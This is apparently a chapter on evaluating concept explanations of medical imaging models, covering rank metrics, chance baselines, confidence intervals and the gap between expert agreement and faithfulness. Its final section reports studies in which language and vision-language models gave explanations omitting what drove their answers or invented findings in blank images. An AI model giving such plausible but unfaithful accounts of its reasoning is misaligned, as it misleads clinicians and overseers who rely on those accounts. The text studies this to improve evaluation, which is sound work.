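Suppose experts marked one concept in each of ten images. Method P ranks all 48 concepts for each image, and the marked concepts have ranks 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 10, 14, 20 and 28. Method Q lists only eight concepts per image, so the other 40 tie for ranks 9 to 48, with an average rank of 28.5. It ranks the marked concepts 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 in the first six images and omits them in the last four.

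| | Mean rank | Median rank | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, all ten images | 8.4 | 3 | 0.392 |
| Q, only the six images with a hit | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.486 |
| Q, missing concepts averaged over ranks 9–48 | 12.9 | 3.5 | 0.309 |
| Q, missing concepts given rank 48 | 20.7 | 3.5 | 0.300 |

Method Q never ranks the marked concept higher than P does, yet it appears better on all three metrics when the evaluator drops the four misses. Including them reverses the result. The rank assigned to a missing concept strongly affects the mean rank but hardly changes the median or MRR. The median is stable only because Q lists more than half of the marked concepts.

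Averaging over the tied ranks is the best default if the unlisted concepts really have equal scores. Assigning them the last rank is a deliberately harsh alternative. Under any rule, the results should include coverage, the share of expert-labelled concepts that received a rank at all (60% for Q).

A cut-off creates the same ambiguity. Wu and colleagues report "mean rank@k" and "median rank@k" for MMCBM with k = 10, defined as the average ranking position of the correct concept. The definition does not cover correct concepts ranked outside the top ten. Recall@10 was 0.57 for the vocabulary taken from reports, so about 43% of the correct concepts were outside the top ten. Suppose the correct concepts inside the top ten had an average rank of 5. The mean rank would be 5 if the rest were left out, and about 7.6 if they were assigned rank 11. It would be about 27 if their actual ranks were used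 and were spread evenly over the remaining places in the full vocabulary of 103.

### What ZebraMap's median rank leaves out

*Rare-Disease Diagnosis on the ZebraMap Multimodal Case Report Dataset* (Islam, Jamal and Alkhathlan, 2026) provides a real example. Its system reads a case report and ranks candidates from a catalogue of 1,727 rare diseases. Each case has one correct disease, so this tests diagnosis rather than explanation, but the rank metrics work the same way.

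In a test of 10,895 cases, the correct disease had a median rank of 1 and a mean rank of 3 when it appeared in the system's retrieved list. Across all cases, the correct disease ranked first in 30.8%, in the top five in 49.96% and in the top ten in 55.1%, and the MRR was 0.39.

The rank averages omit at least 38% of the test set. A median of 1 requires the correct disease to be ranked first in at least half of the included cases. It was ranked first in 30.8% of all cases, so the included cases can make up at most 61.6% of the total. If every case counted, the median rank would be between 6 and 10, because just under half of the correct diseases were in the top five.

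The omitted cases probably include a disproportionate number of the rarest diseases, because the correct answer reached the top ten only 21% of the time for diseases with one to four training cases. Giving every missing disease the last rank would not make the mean useful either, since it would rise from 3 to more than 600.

Islam and colleagues state the exclusion in their methods and above the results, and they report recall over the full test set, so a reader of their paper can see the problem. Quoting only the median rank, however, would give a false impression of the system.

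### The SNOMED CT study as a model for reporting

*SNOMED CT Concept Recommendation from Masked Clinical Context* shows how to report rank metrics so that missing and rare concepts remain visible. The study tests the recovery of hidden medical terms, so its scores are not suitable targets for concept explanations.

The best method compared the words around the gap with the words that had surrounded each concept in the training notes. It ranked 5,317 candidates for each of 12,809 hidden terms. Its Recall@10 was 33.43% and its MRR was 0.2114, both with confidence intervals. The researchers then divided the results by the number of training notes that contained the concept:

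| Training notes with the concept | Test items | Recall@10 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1,641 | 7.74% | 991 |
| 3–10 | 2,739 | 16.61% | 174 |
| More than 10 | 8,429 | 43.90% | 14 |

The overall recall mostly reflects common concepts, which make up two-thirds of the test items. The method usually failed on concepts that appeared in no more than two training notes, and these make up about two-thirds of the vocabulary. Their median rank of 991 still puts them ahead of about four-fifths of the candidates, so the method had learned something about rare concepts, but not enough to help a user who sees ten suggestions.

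Another 1,370 test items had correct concepts that were missing from the candidate list, so no method in the study could have found them. The researchers reported these items separately and also gave results that counted them all as failures, which lowered Recall@10 to 30.20% and MRR to 0.1910. Evaluators of concept explanations can do the same when experts mark findings that the model's vocabulary lacks.

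The study also shows why MRR should be reported with other metrics. The correct concept was in the top five only 26% of the time, although the MRR of 0.2114, whose reciprocal is 4.7, might suggest that it usually ranked around fifth. The method ranked the correct concept first for 14.81% of the items, and those items account for 70% of the MRR.

### Average precision and nDCG

When experts mark several concepts per image, average precision is usually a better summary than MRR because it uses all of them. The evaluator finds the precision at the rank of each labelled concept and averages the results:

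AP = (1/g) × Σ i/r_i

Here g is the number of labelled concepts, and r_i is the rank of the i-th labelled concept from the top. For image A, AP is (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/9)/3 = 0.611. Image B scores 0.5 and image C scores (1/3 + 2/12)/2 = 0.25, so the mean average precision (MAP) is 0.454. Two of these values match earlier results by coincidence. Moving hyperpigmentation to rank 6 raises image C's score from 0.25 to 0.333 but leaves MRR unchanged. If each case has only one label, AP equals the reciprocal rank and so adds no information.

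*EMR-based medical knowledge representation and inference via Markov random fields* (Zhao, Jiang and Guan, 2017) computes AP by dividing the summed precisions by the number of correct items, even if the method returns fewer of them. Missing items then count as zero. If the only correct concepts a method returned for image A were plaque and scale, at ranks 1 and 4, its AP would be (1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5. Dividing by the two correct concepts returned would give 0.75 and ignore the missing erythema.

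Their results also show why average precision is useful alongside recall. They ranked diseases for 186 patient records with about three correct diseases each. A simple method based on how often symptoms and diseases occur together had a higher recall@10 than a naive Bayes classifier (0.510 compared with 0.471) but a lower mean average precision (0.319 compared with 0.346). The simple method found more of the correct diseases in the top ten but tended to place correct diseases lower in the list.

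Normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) also uses every label, but it reduces the credit for lower ranks more gradually:

DCG = Σ gain/log₂(r + 1)

nDCG = DCG/(DCG of a perfect ordering)

With yes-or-no labels, each labelled concept has a gain of 1. For image A, DCG is 1 + 0.431 + 0.301 = 1.732. A perfect order would give 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 = 2.131, so nDCG is 0.813. Images B and C score 0.631 and 0.472, so the mean nDCG across the three images is 0.639. nDCG@k counts only the top k concepts, and the mean nDCG@5 is 0.536.

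Full-list nDCG can be high for a bad ranking when the vocabulary is short. If both labelled concepts in image C ranked last, at 11 and 12, its nDCG would still be 0.34. Evaluators should therefore compare full-list values only between models that rank the same vocabulary for the same cases.

nDCG's main advantage is that it accepts graded labels. In the earlier example with three dermatologists, the evaluator can set each concept's gain to the share of dermatologists who marked it, which is 1 for plaque, 2/3 for scale, 2/3 for erythema and 1/3 for crust. If the model ranks crust second and the others as before, nDCG is 0.895. Crust earns some credit, but less than a concept that all three dermatologists marked.

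Lazard and colleagues use nDCG@10 to score the ranked pathology terms before a language model turns them into a description. Decomposing the embedding of a whole slide scored 0.62, and decomposing each small tile of the slide scored 0.53, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The scores depend on a language model's judgement of how relevant each term was to the reference. The ranked terms describe whole disease classes, so a high score does not mean that the list for any one patient is in the right order.

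## Judging whether a score is good: chance, simple baselines, experts and uncertainty

The model in the invented example has a mean precision@5 of 0.267, a mean recall@5 of 0.722 and an MRR of 0.611. The precision looks poor and the recall looks good, although both are calculated from the same four hits. To judge these scores, an evaluator needs to know what a random list would score, what a list made without looking at the image would score, and how well experts agree. The number of patients matters too, because a model can score well by luck on a few patients.

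### Chance levels

Suppose a program shuffles the N concepts for each case. Each of the top k places is equally likely to hold any concept, so the probability that it holds an expert-labelled one is g/N. The top k therefore contain kg/N hits on average. Dividing by k gives the expected precision, and dividing by g gives the expected recall:

expected precision@k = g/N

expected recall@k = k/N

F1@k is 2h/(k + g), so its expected value in a random ranking is 2kg/(N(k + g)). A labelled concept is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to N, so its expected rank is (N + 1)/2. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) uses this value in a test that ranks the true concept among five candidates, where the mean rank by chance is 3.

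MRR takes more work because it depends on whichever labelled concept comes first. In image C, the experts marked two of the 12 concepts, and two concepts can occupy 66 different pairs of ranks. The better-placed one is first in 11 of these pairs, second in 10, third in 9, and so on down to eleventh in a single pair. The expected reciprocal rank is therefore

(11/1 + 10/2 + 9/3 + … + 1/11)/66 = 25.24/66 = 0.382

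The probability that the first labelled concept has rank r in a random ranking is C(N − r, g − 1)/C(N, g), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The expected reciprocal rank is 0.481 for image A and 0.259 for image B, and the chance MRR for the three images is 0.374. The model's reciprocal rank for image C was 0.333, slightly worse than chance, even though third place looks respectable.

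| Metric | Chance | Model | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean precision@5 | 0.167 | 0.267 | 0.40 |
| Mean recall@5 | 0.417 | 0.722 | 1 |
| Mean F1@5 | 0.230 | 0.373 | 0.55 |
| Mean rank, all labels | 6.5 | 5.17 | 1.67 |
| MRR | 0.374 | 0.611 | 1 |

Dividing the model's gain over chance by the largest possible gain puts the metrics on a common scale. The result is 0.43 for precision, 0.52 for recall and 0.38 for MRR. Precision and recall are much closer on this scale than in their raw scores. The model beats chance on every metric, but three images are weak evidence, since a random order would reach a mean recall@5 of 0.722 or more about 13% of the time.

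Chance scores are high here because the vocabulary is small. The next table shows them for a case with three labelled concepts and vocabularies of 12, 48 (as in SkinCon) and 989 concepts (as in the pathology study below).

| Vocabulary size | Precision@5 | Recall@5 | Mean rank | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.250 | 0.417 | 6.5 | 0.481 |
| 48 | 0.063 | 0.104 | 24.5 | 0.193 |
| 989 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 495 | 0.018 |

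Shuffling 12 concepts gives an MRR of 0.48, but the same score would be excellent with 989 concepts. The chest X-ray comparison by Rafferty and colleagues needs the same caution because its vocabulary has 11 concepts. Chance recall there rises from 0.09 when one concept is listed to 0.45 when five are.

### Always listing the commonest concepts

Beating a random order is easy when some concepts are much more common than others. A stronger baseline gives every patient the same list, with the most common concepts first. Its precision@k is the average prevalence of the top k concepts across cases.

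Suppose experts mark an average of 3.3 of 48 concepts per image, and the five most common concepts appear on 60%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 20% of images. A fixed list that predicts those five for every image has a precision@5 of 0.40, compared with 0.069 for chance (five concepts picked at random). Its pooled recall is 2.0/3.3, or 0.61, compared with 0.10 for chance. A model with a precision@5 of 0.40 would score almost six times the chance level but no better than the fixed list. The evaluator should count concept frequencies in the training data so that the baseline doesn't use the test labels.

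*SNOMED CT Concept Recommendation from Masked Clinical Context* includes a frequency baseline, which ranks all 5,317 candidates by the number of training notes that contain them. Ranking them at random would give a Recall@10 of about 0.002.

| Method | Recall@10 | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest concepts first | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| Concepts from the ten most similar training notes | 0.085 | 0.038 |
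| Concepts that co-occur with the note's other correct concepts | 0.069 | 0.044 |
| Words around the gap | 0.334 | 0.211 |

The two middle methods score far above chance, but comparing them with the baseline shows that they add little beyond knowing which concepts are common, even though one of them had access to every other correct concept in the note. The best method found nearly seven times as many correct concepts as the baseline, so frequency alone can't explain its score.

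Frequency also affects scores for individual concepts. *Automatically pre-screening patients for the rare disease aromatic l-amino acid decarboxylase deficiency* describes software that detects clinical signs in the records of 291 patients. For each sign, it ranks the patients and reports average precision. Ranking patients at random gives an average precision about equal to the sign's prevalence, so the study also reports "lift", average precision divided by prevalence. The last column below instead divides the gain over prevalence by the largest possible gain.

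| Sign | Prevalence | Average precision | Lift | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy or seizures | 0.704 | 0.989 | 1.40 | 0.96 |
| Cerebral palsy | 0.230 | 0.949 | 4.12 | 0.93 |
| Insomnia | 0.082 | 0.110 | 1.33 | 0.03 |

Epilepsy and insomnia have almost the same lift, although the software detects epilepsy nearly perfectly and insomnia hardly at all. Lift cannot exceed 1 divided by prevalence, which is 1.42 for epilepsy. Lift is therefore misleading for common concepts, and the share of the possible gain over chance is safer to report.

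### Listing what is typical of the diagnosis

The hardest simple baseline to beat takes the model's predicted diagnosis and lists the concepts that experts marked most often on training images with that diagnosis. It uses no other information from the image. Suppose image A shows psoriasis, the model diagnoses it correctly, and the three most common concepts on psoriasis images in the training data are plaque, scale and erythema. The baseline gets three hits in its top three, while the model's own explanation gets one.

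An explanation that fails to beat this baseline has not been shown to add anything about the patient beyond the diagnosis. A clinician could get an equally accurate list by looking up the diagnosis in a table. The model may still have used the image, because a list ranked by contribution can describe the model's computation well yet omit visible features. Patients with the same disease may also differ too little for any list to do better. If the labels came from general descriptions of each disease, the baseline would be almost impossible to beat.

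This baseline has already matched or beaten more sophisticated methods. In the skin-tone audit of SkinCon, a score based only on disease found potential erythema omissions better than three label-error detectors did. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* also reports that the baseline's AUC fell only from 0.723 to 0.718 when each image's own label was excluded from its score. For hyperpigmentation, the best detector roughly matched the baseline, scoring 0.751 against the baseline's 0.749.

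Two further checks can show whether a list is specific to the patient. The evaluator can calculate recall using only the expert-labelled concepts outside the baseline's top k, such as an ulcer on a psoriasis image. The baseline scores 0 on these concepts, so a model cannot score hits by repeating the baseline's list. The evaluator can also swap lists between patients with the same predicted diagnosis and score them again. If the average score hardly drops, the lists are not specific to individual patients.

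### Random explanations in MorphoRecoveryBench

The formulas for chance apply when a script counts exact matches. If a language model writes the explanation or judges the matches, the evaluator has to measure chance by experiment. Lazard and colleagues did this for MorphoRecoveryBench, their benchmark for explanations of models that classify whole pathology slides.

The benchmark has seven tasks across six organs, each with two classes. Five tasks separate tumour types, such as the two main forms of lung cancer in the dataset, and the other two distinguish molecular subtypes of breast and colorectal cancer. Eleven of the classes have a well-documented appearance under the microscope. For each of these, the researchers collected the known features from the literature, and a pathologist reduced them to a reference description of one to three sentences.

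The evaluation proceeds as follows:

1. An explanation method calculates how much each of 989 concepts contributes to the classifier's output, then averages the contributions over slides.
2. A language model turns the resulting list into a short description of the class.
3. A language model acting as judge splits this description into claims and compares them with the reference. Precision is the share of claims that match, recall is the share of reference features that the description covers, and F1 combines them.

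The researchers also scored the list directly with nDCG@10, which rewards placing relevant concepts near the top. For the random baseline, they drew as many concepts as their method, SCOPE, normally uses, gave them random weights, and put them through the same writing and judging steps. They repeated this 20 times per class.

| Method | Judge F1 | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random concepts | 0.09 | 0.07 |
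| Similarity to all 989 concepts | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Sparse decomposition of each small tile of the slide | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Sparse decomposition of the whole slide (SCOPE) | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The plain similarity method's F1 did not differ significantly from that of random concepts (p = 0.58), while both sparse methods beat random concepts in all eleven classes. Keeping only the 25 most similar concepts per tile raised the similarity method's F1 to 0.31. The tile-level sparse method uses about as many, so shorter lists explain only part of its advantage.

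Without the random baseline, a reader might take 0.11 for modest success. The classifier behind that score was nearly as accurate as the one behind the tile-level sparse method, with an average AUROC of 0.88 compared with 0.90, so good classification was a poor guide to the quality of the explanation. The random score varied widely between classes, from 0.02 for lobular breast cancer to 0.23 for basal-like breast cancer, where the similarity method scored only 0.20.

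A pathologist graded 47 of the explanations by the same procedure, and the resulting F1 scores correlated with the judge's at 0.87. This supports using the judge to compare methods, but highly correlated scores can still differ in value. The judge is instructed to accept clinically associated features as matches, which may make it lenient. That leniency would also raise the scores of random explanations, so the gap between a method and the random baseline is more informative than the method's score alone.

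The language models also add noise to the scores. When the researchers repeated the writing and judging 20 times for the same SCOPE lists, the standard deviation of F1 ranged from 0.04 to 0.18 depending on the class, so a difference of 0.1 on one class could easily come from the wording of a summary. The 989-concept vocabulary also limits the scores. Adding the reference concepts it lacked raised recall by an average of 8 percentage points.

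MorphoRecoveryBench scores explanations of classes and has no labels for individual patients, so SCOPE's 0.50 can't be compared with a mean F1@k over cases. A diagnosis-only baseline would also be useless here, because a program that looked up each class in a textbook would score almost perfectly. The benchmark tests whether a method can extract known features from a classifier trained without labels for them.

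### Another expert as the yardstick

Experts looking at the same image often mark different concepts, so the score another expert would get is a fairer and more realistic target than a perfect score. To measure it, the evaluator holds out one expert, builds the reference from the others, and scores both the held-out expert and the model against it with the same k.

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) used this design for diagnoses. Three dermatologists each gave up to three ranked diagnoses for each of 78 cases, and holding out each dermatologist in turn produced 234 comparisons. If the held-out dermatologist had listed two diagnoses, the model could use only its top two. The table compares the dermatologists with Gemini 3 Flash, the best of three inexpensive general-purpose models. The model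 was given only the photographs.

| Measure of agreement | Held-out dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Any listed diagnosis matches either colleague | 0.744 | 0.684 |
| Top diagnosis matches either colleague | 0.581 | 0.551 |
| Any listed diagnosis matches both colleagues | 0.308 | 0.308 |
| Top diagnosis matches the colleagues' combined first choice | 0.286 | 0.291 |

The model's score of 0.291 is low, but slightly higher than the dermatologist's 0.286. On the more lenient measures, the model scores lower than the dermatologist, so whether it has reached the level of a dermatologist depends on the definition of agreement.

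The absolute values are probably lower than they would be on ordinary cases. The public dataset doesn't record which dermatologist gave which diagnosis. Dolphin and Knowles could reconstruct this for only 78 of 318 suitable cases, and those 78 tended to be harder. The comparison also slightly disadvantages one of the other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, because about a tenth of its diagnoses didn't match any category in the dataset and counted as wrong, whereas the dermatologists' labels were already in those categories.

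The method carries over to concepts. In the earlier example with three dermatologists, the first marked plaque, scale and erythema on image A, the second marked plaque, erythema and crust, and the third marked plaque and scale. Suppose the model ranks plaque first, crust second and an unmarked concept third. If the reference contains every concept that at least one of the two remaining dermatologists marked, the precisions are:

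| Held-out dermatologist | k | Dermatologist's precision | Model's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| Mean | | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The model's score of 0.67 can now be compared with a human score of 0.89. To compute a human score for rank metrics such as MRR, the experts have to rank their concepts, because a set of ticks has no order. A model could also beat the human score, since one trained on many experts' labels may agree with a panel better than any one member does.

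An evaluator with enough staff can instead have one group of experts set the reference and score a second group against it. Lee and colleagues did this for their hospital notes. The three managers, working without software, had R-precisions of 0.636, 0.637 and 0.623, compared with 0.620 for the software. But the managers and the reference panel worked at the same hospital under the same coding guidance, so shared mistakes may have raised the managers' scores.

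Results for individual experts are worth reporting because an average can hide differences between them. With software suggestions, the average R-precision improved by 0.042, but one manager's score rose from 0.623 to 0.727 and another's fell from 0.636 to 0.625.

### Confidence intervals from resampling patients

The bootstrap estimates how much a score would vary with a different set of patients. A program draws n patients at random with replacement from a test set of n, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the metrics. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each metric forms a 95% confidence interval.

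The program has to resample patients rather than images or labels, because results for images of the same patient tend to be right or wrong together. In the SNOMED CT study, the 12,809 test items come from only 68 notes, so the researchers resampled whole notes and got an interval for Recall@10 of 31.87% to 34.87%. Treating the items as independent would give roughly 32.6% to 34.2%, little more than half as wide.

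Pooling several experts can cause the same mistake. Lee and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.621 to 0.651 for one manager's R-precision and 0.623 to 0.640 for all three combined. The combined interval is narrower by a factor of about the square root of three, as it would be if the managers had coded different notes. But they coded the same notes, and their choices had an average overlap of 0.915 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the second and third managers added much less information than the narrower interval implies.

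The bootstrap is unreliable with very few patients. For the three invented images, it gives an interval for mean recall@5 of 0.50 to 1, which excludes the chance level of 0.417, even though a random order does at least as well as the model 13% of the time. Resampling patients also doesn't show how much retraining would change a model. Lazard and colleagues trained each of their classifiers five times, and for one colorectal cancer class the tile-level sparse method averaged an F1 of 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.21 between runs.

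### Comparing methods on the same patients

Two methods tested on the same patients usually do well or badly on the same cases. The evaluator should therefore calculate the difference between their scores within each bootstrap sample and form an interval for that difference.

In the SNOMED CT study, the best method had a Recall@10 of 33.43%, and a hybrid that also used similar training notes had 31.99%. The paired difference was −1.44 percentage points, with an interval from −1.84 to −1.04, so the hybrid was slightly but consistently worse even though its score lies inside the best method's interval. Comparisons with baselines should also use paired differences, because a model's interval can exclude chance while the interval for its advantage over the diagnosis-only list includes zero.

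### Rare concepts and patient subgroups

An average doesn't show which concepts account for an improvement. The SNOMED CT study also tested a method that compressed the same word counts into 96 numbers. Its overall Recall@10 was 17.10%, about half that of the best method. For concepts found in more than ten training notes, it scored 20.24% and the best method scored 43.90%, but for concepts found in one or two notes, the scores were 6.22% and 7.74%. About 95% of the best method's additional correct answers involved common concepts. Someone who mainly needs to find rare signs would have little reason to prefer either method.

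Results for patient subgroups need their own chance levels and baselines. If experts mark four concepts per image on light skin and three on dark skin, chance precision is a third higher on light skin, so a model could score higher there without being more accurate. Baseline scores can also differ between subgroups. In the skin-tone audit, the disease-only score had an AUC of 0.760 for finding potential erythema omissions on light skin and 0.618 on dark skin.

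Small groups also have wide intervals. With duplicates removed, SkinCon has almost five times as many images of light skin as of dark skin, so an interval for dark skin would be about 2.2 times as wide as the one for light skin if scores varied equally in both groups. Finding no significant difference in such a sample is poor evidence that a model works equally well for everyone.

### What to report

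Published studies often report only some of the relevant metrics. Lee and colleagues report precision, recall and F1 at two cut-offs but no rank metrics. Islam and colleagues report recall, MRR and the mean and median rank but omit precision and F1, an omission that matters less when each case has one correct disease. The choice of cut-off can also reverse a conclusion, as it did when Lee and colleagues compared their software with the unaided managers.

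An evaluation of concept explanations should report:

- the source of the expert labels, the vocabulary size N, and the average and range of g
- the rules for ranking concepts, matching terms and breaking ties
- precision, recall and F1 at values of k fixed in advance, averaged over cases
- median rank, mean rank and MRR, with their formulas and the share of labelled concepts that received a rank
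- the chance level and best possible value of each metric
- the scores of the commonest-concepts and diagnosis-only lists
- the score of a held-out expert, if several experts labelled the same cases
- confidence intervals from resampling patients, and paired differences between methods
- results by concept frequency and patient subgroup, with the number of cases in each

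## Why agreement with experts does not establish faithfulness

Suppose a skin model does well on every comparison in the previous section. Its lists beat the simple baselines, and they agree with a panel of dermatologists as closely as another dermatologist's would. This doesn't show that the model diagnoses skin disease for the same reasons dermatologists do, because calculating an alignment score doesn't involve checking how the model reached its diagnoses.

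### The missing premise

The tempting argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The concepts on the model's list match the ones the expert marked.
2. The expert's concepts are the right reasons for the diagnosis.
3. Therefore, the model reached its diagnosis for the right reasons.

Alignment scores measure how far premise 1 holds. Premise 2 is often reasonable, at least if the experts marked only what mattered for the diagnosis. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also requires that the list show what the model used. A student can copy an answer from a neighbour and then write out a correct textbook derivation that played no part in getting the answer.

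In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the two stated premises concern plausibility and the missing one concerns faithfulness. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines plausibility as agreement with human labels. Alignment metrics can't supply the missing premise because the human knowledge they use as a reference is independent of the model, as *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out. An alignment score is a function A(L, E) of the ranked list L and the expert label set E. The model's computation can affect the score only through L, so two models with the same list get the same score, however differently they work.

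Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system with a separate component that learned to write explanations from human-written examples. Its output may be convincing, but nothing ties it to the model's decision. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case. A judge who sees a sensible explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may take it as the model's actual reasoning and rely on it, whereas an absurd explanation would at least raise doubts.

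### Two models with the same list

In the invented example, the experts marked plaque, scale and erythema for image A. Two models use the same concept predictor, so both give scale a probability of 0.5, and both rank plaque first, scale fourth and erythema ninth.

The concept model calculates its score for psoriasis as a weighted sum of the 12 concept probabilities, with a weight of 4 for the concept "scale". The ruler model does not use the probabilities and adds 3 to the score if the photograph contains a ruler. The clinic that supplied its training images photographed psoriasis next to a ruler to track the size of the plaques, so this rule works well on the clinic's images.

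| Image A | Concept model | Ruler model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision@5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Recall@5 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Mean rank of the labelled concepts | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 | 1 |
| Change in score after removing "scale" (probability set to 0) | −2.0 | 0 |
| Change in score after erasing the ruler | 0 | −3.0 |

If the evaluator ranks concepts by predicted probability, the two models get the same value on every alignment metric for every image, so more patients or better annotators would not distinguish them. But the ruler model is likely to miss psoriasis in a photograph without a ruler, whatever the skin looks like.

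Ranking by contribution would separate them. None of the 12 concepts contributes to the ruler model's score, so they tie, and its expected precision@5 falls to the chance level of 0.25. However, calculating contributions requires examining how the output depends on the concepts, which is enough to identify the ruler model without expert labels. This kind of difference can appear in XpertCausal's lists but not in XpertXAI's, which rank concepts by probability.

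Real models can have a similar second route to the diagnosis. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes models that predict from the concepts plus other information, such as an embedding of the image, because using only the concepts limits accuracy. A ruler could influence the diagnosis through that embedding.

Rulers are also common in real data. *CAMEO* (2026) reports that one recurs in the upper-right corner of images in HAM10000, a public collection of dermatoscope images, and that heatmaps of a classifier's attention consistently highlight it. The heatmap method responds strongly to any sharp edge, so this alone doesn't show that the classifier uses the ruler. *CAMEO* also cites stronger evidence from an earlier study by Bissoto and colleagues. Their skin classifiers stayed accurate even when the lesion was removed from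 the image, so something else in the photographs must have been informative.

### Four combinations

Because alignment and faithfulness can vary separately, an explanation can have either one without the other.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| High alignment | The concept model, if it detects the concepts well | The ruler model, if its concept predictor is equally good |
| Low alignment | An explanation that names the ink mark a classifier relies on | A description of heart-trace findings in a blank image |

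*CoPA* (2025), a concept-based model for skin lesions, probably combines high alignment with faithful explanations. The paper reports that on Derm7pt, correcting one of the model's predicted concepts raised diagnostic accuracy by 0.5% and correcting two raised it by 1.1%, while corrupting one or two lowered it by 2.4% and 3.2%. The losses show that the diagnoses depend on the concepts, and the small gains would be expected if most concepts were already right. The paper describes this as heavy reliance, which seems too strong because most correct diagnoses stayed correct with two wrong concepts.

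An explanation can match expert annotations well and still be unfaithful, because it can list only sensible findings yet omit the one that most affected the model's answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measured how much each piece of information in a medical exam question affected a language model's answers, and compared this with the effect implied by the model's explanations. On one question, the patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect on the answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, but its explanations never mentioned it. An alignment score can reflect such an omission only if an expert marked the missing item.

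Explanations can be both poorly aligned with expert annotations and unfaithful. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) replaced the images in Italian medical questions. Given a blank image with a question about a heart attack, several models confidently described findings on an ECG that wasn't there. Given the same question with different images, models sometimes gave the same answer but supported it with contradictory descriptions. They had apparently chosen the answer from the text and then described an image to fit it.

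An explanation can be faithful but match expert annotations poorly if the model detects a concept wrongly and then uses it. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) replaced a cancer-imaging model's wrong concept predictions with the true labels and left its diagnostic stage unchanged. The AUC for diagnosis rose by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules, so the wrong concepts had been affecting the diagnoses, especially for nodules. A faithful explanation has to list those concepts, and each one counts as an error when compared with the expert annotations. The same applies to the correct diagnoses that *ReCAP* traced to at least one wrong concept.

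The table simplifies faithfulness, which is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg note that any explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, and they recommend asking whether it is faithful enough for its purpose. Faithfulness can also vary within one list of concepts. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) masked the parts of an image associated with each concept and measured how the concept's score responded. The strength of the response differed between concepts, so a result for "scale" is weak evidence about "ulcer".

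### Ink under a clinical name

A model can also rely on something no expert would give as a reason. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, looked for such features in models that take both images and text. They asked the models whether skin lesions were benign or malignant, and tested a vocabulary of 20,000 common English words plus dermatology terms from SkinCon. Their method adapts TCAV to work without hand-picked example images for each concept. A separate model that matches images with text scores how well each word fits each image, and a regression finds the direction in the tested model's activations that best predicts those scores. The method then ranks the words by how sensitive the log-probability of "malignant" is to each word's direction, averaged over the images. This gives one ranking for the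 whole task rather than one per patient.

Janizek and colleagues first tested the method on simple drawings, using models they had trained to depend on known features. Its scores correlated with the measured effects of those features (r = 0.53), although it failed for features defined by position in the image. When a feature's usual association with the label was reversed in the test images, the method identified the direction of that feature's effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for an approach that did not use the model's internals.

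For one model, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, the words that raised the probability of malignancy included "Purpura/Petechiae" (purple spots caused by bleeding under the skin) and "tattoo". The images that best matched these directions instead showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy, so the model was detecting a sign that a doctor had already found the lesion suspicious.

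To check, the researchers drew purple dots on computer-generated pictures of plain skin. The dots raised the predicted probability of malignancy. When the prompt also contained example cases, the effect persisted on dark skin but not on light skin, as expected from the ranking.

A related model, OpenFlamingo-4B, gave lower probabilities of malignancy to generated pictures of faces and scalps than to pictures of plain skin, which could lead to missed cancers. On chest X-rays, the word "wiring" corresponded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. The researchers found this shortcut by looking at the best-matching images and did not report an editing test for it.

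A list that included ink would describe this model well but score badly against a dermatologist's labels. However, the method's output for the ink was "Purpura/Petechiae". If that name were in the list for a patient who really had purpura, it would count as a hit even if the model was responding to ink. The same shortcut can therefore lower or raise an alignment score, depending on the name the explanation method assigns to it.

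### Concepts around the edge of the lesion

Disagreement with experts does not show that a model is using a shortcut, because the explanation may be incomplete. For example, *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) explains a trained classifier using language-anchored decomposition, which leaves the classifier unchanged. A language model proposes 25 visual concepts for each diagnosis, and a second model maps where each concept appears in the image. The method then works out how to rebuild the classifier's activations from these maps.

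On HAM10000, the concepts fell mostly on the lesion's border and the surrounding skin. For ordinary moles, "irregular shape" and "skin irregularity" were active in a ring around the pigmented centre but not in the centre itself. For melanoma, "surrounding redness" and "scaly patches" lay on the margin and the adjacent skin. Dermatologists give more weight to the structures inside a lesion, so the maps would agree poorly with regions that experts outlined.

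The researchers' own tests suggest that the classifier does not diagnose lesions by their edges, although these maps might give that impression. Adding the top concepts back restored the prediction almost completely, with a score of 0.980. But removing them had a much weaker effect than it did on photographs of the retina (0.418 compared with 0.954), so the classifier's prediction mostly did not depend on them.

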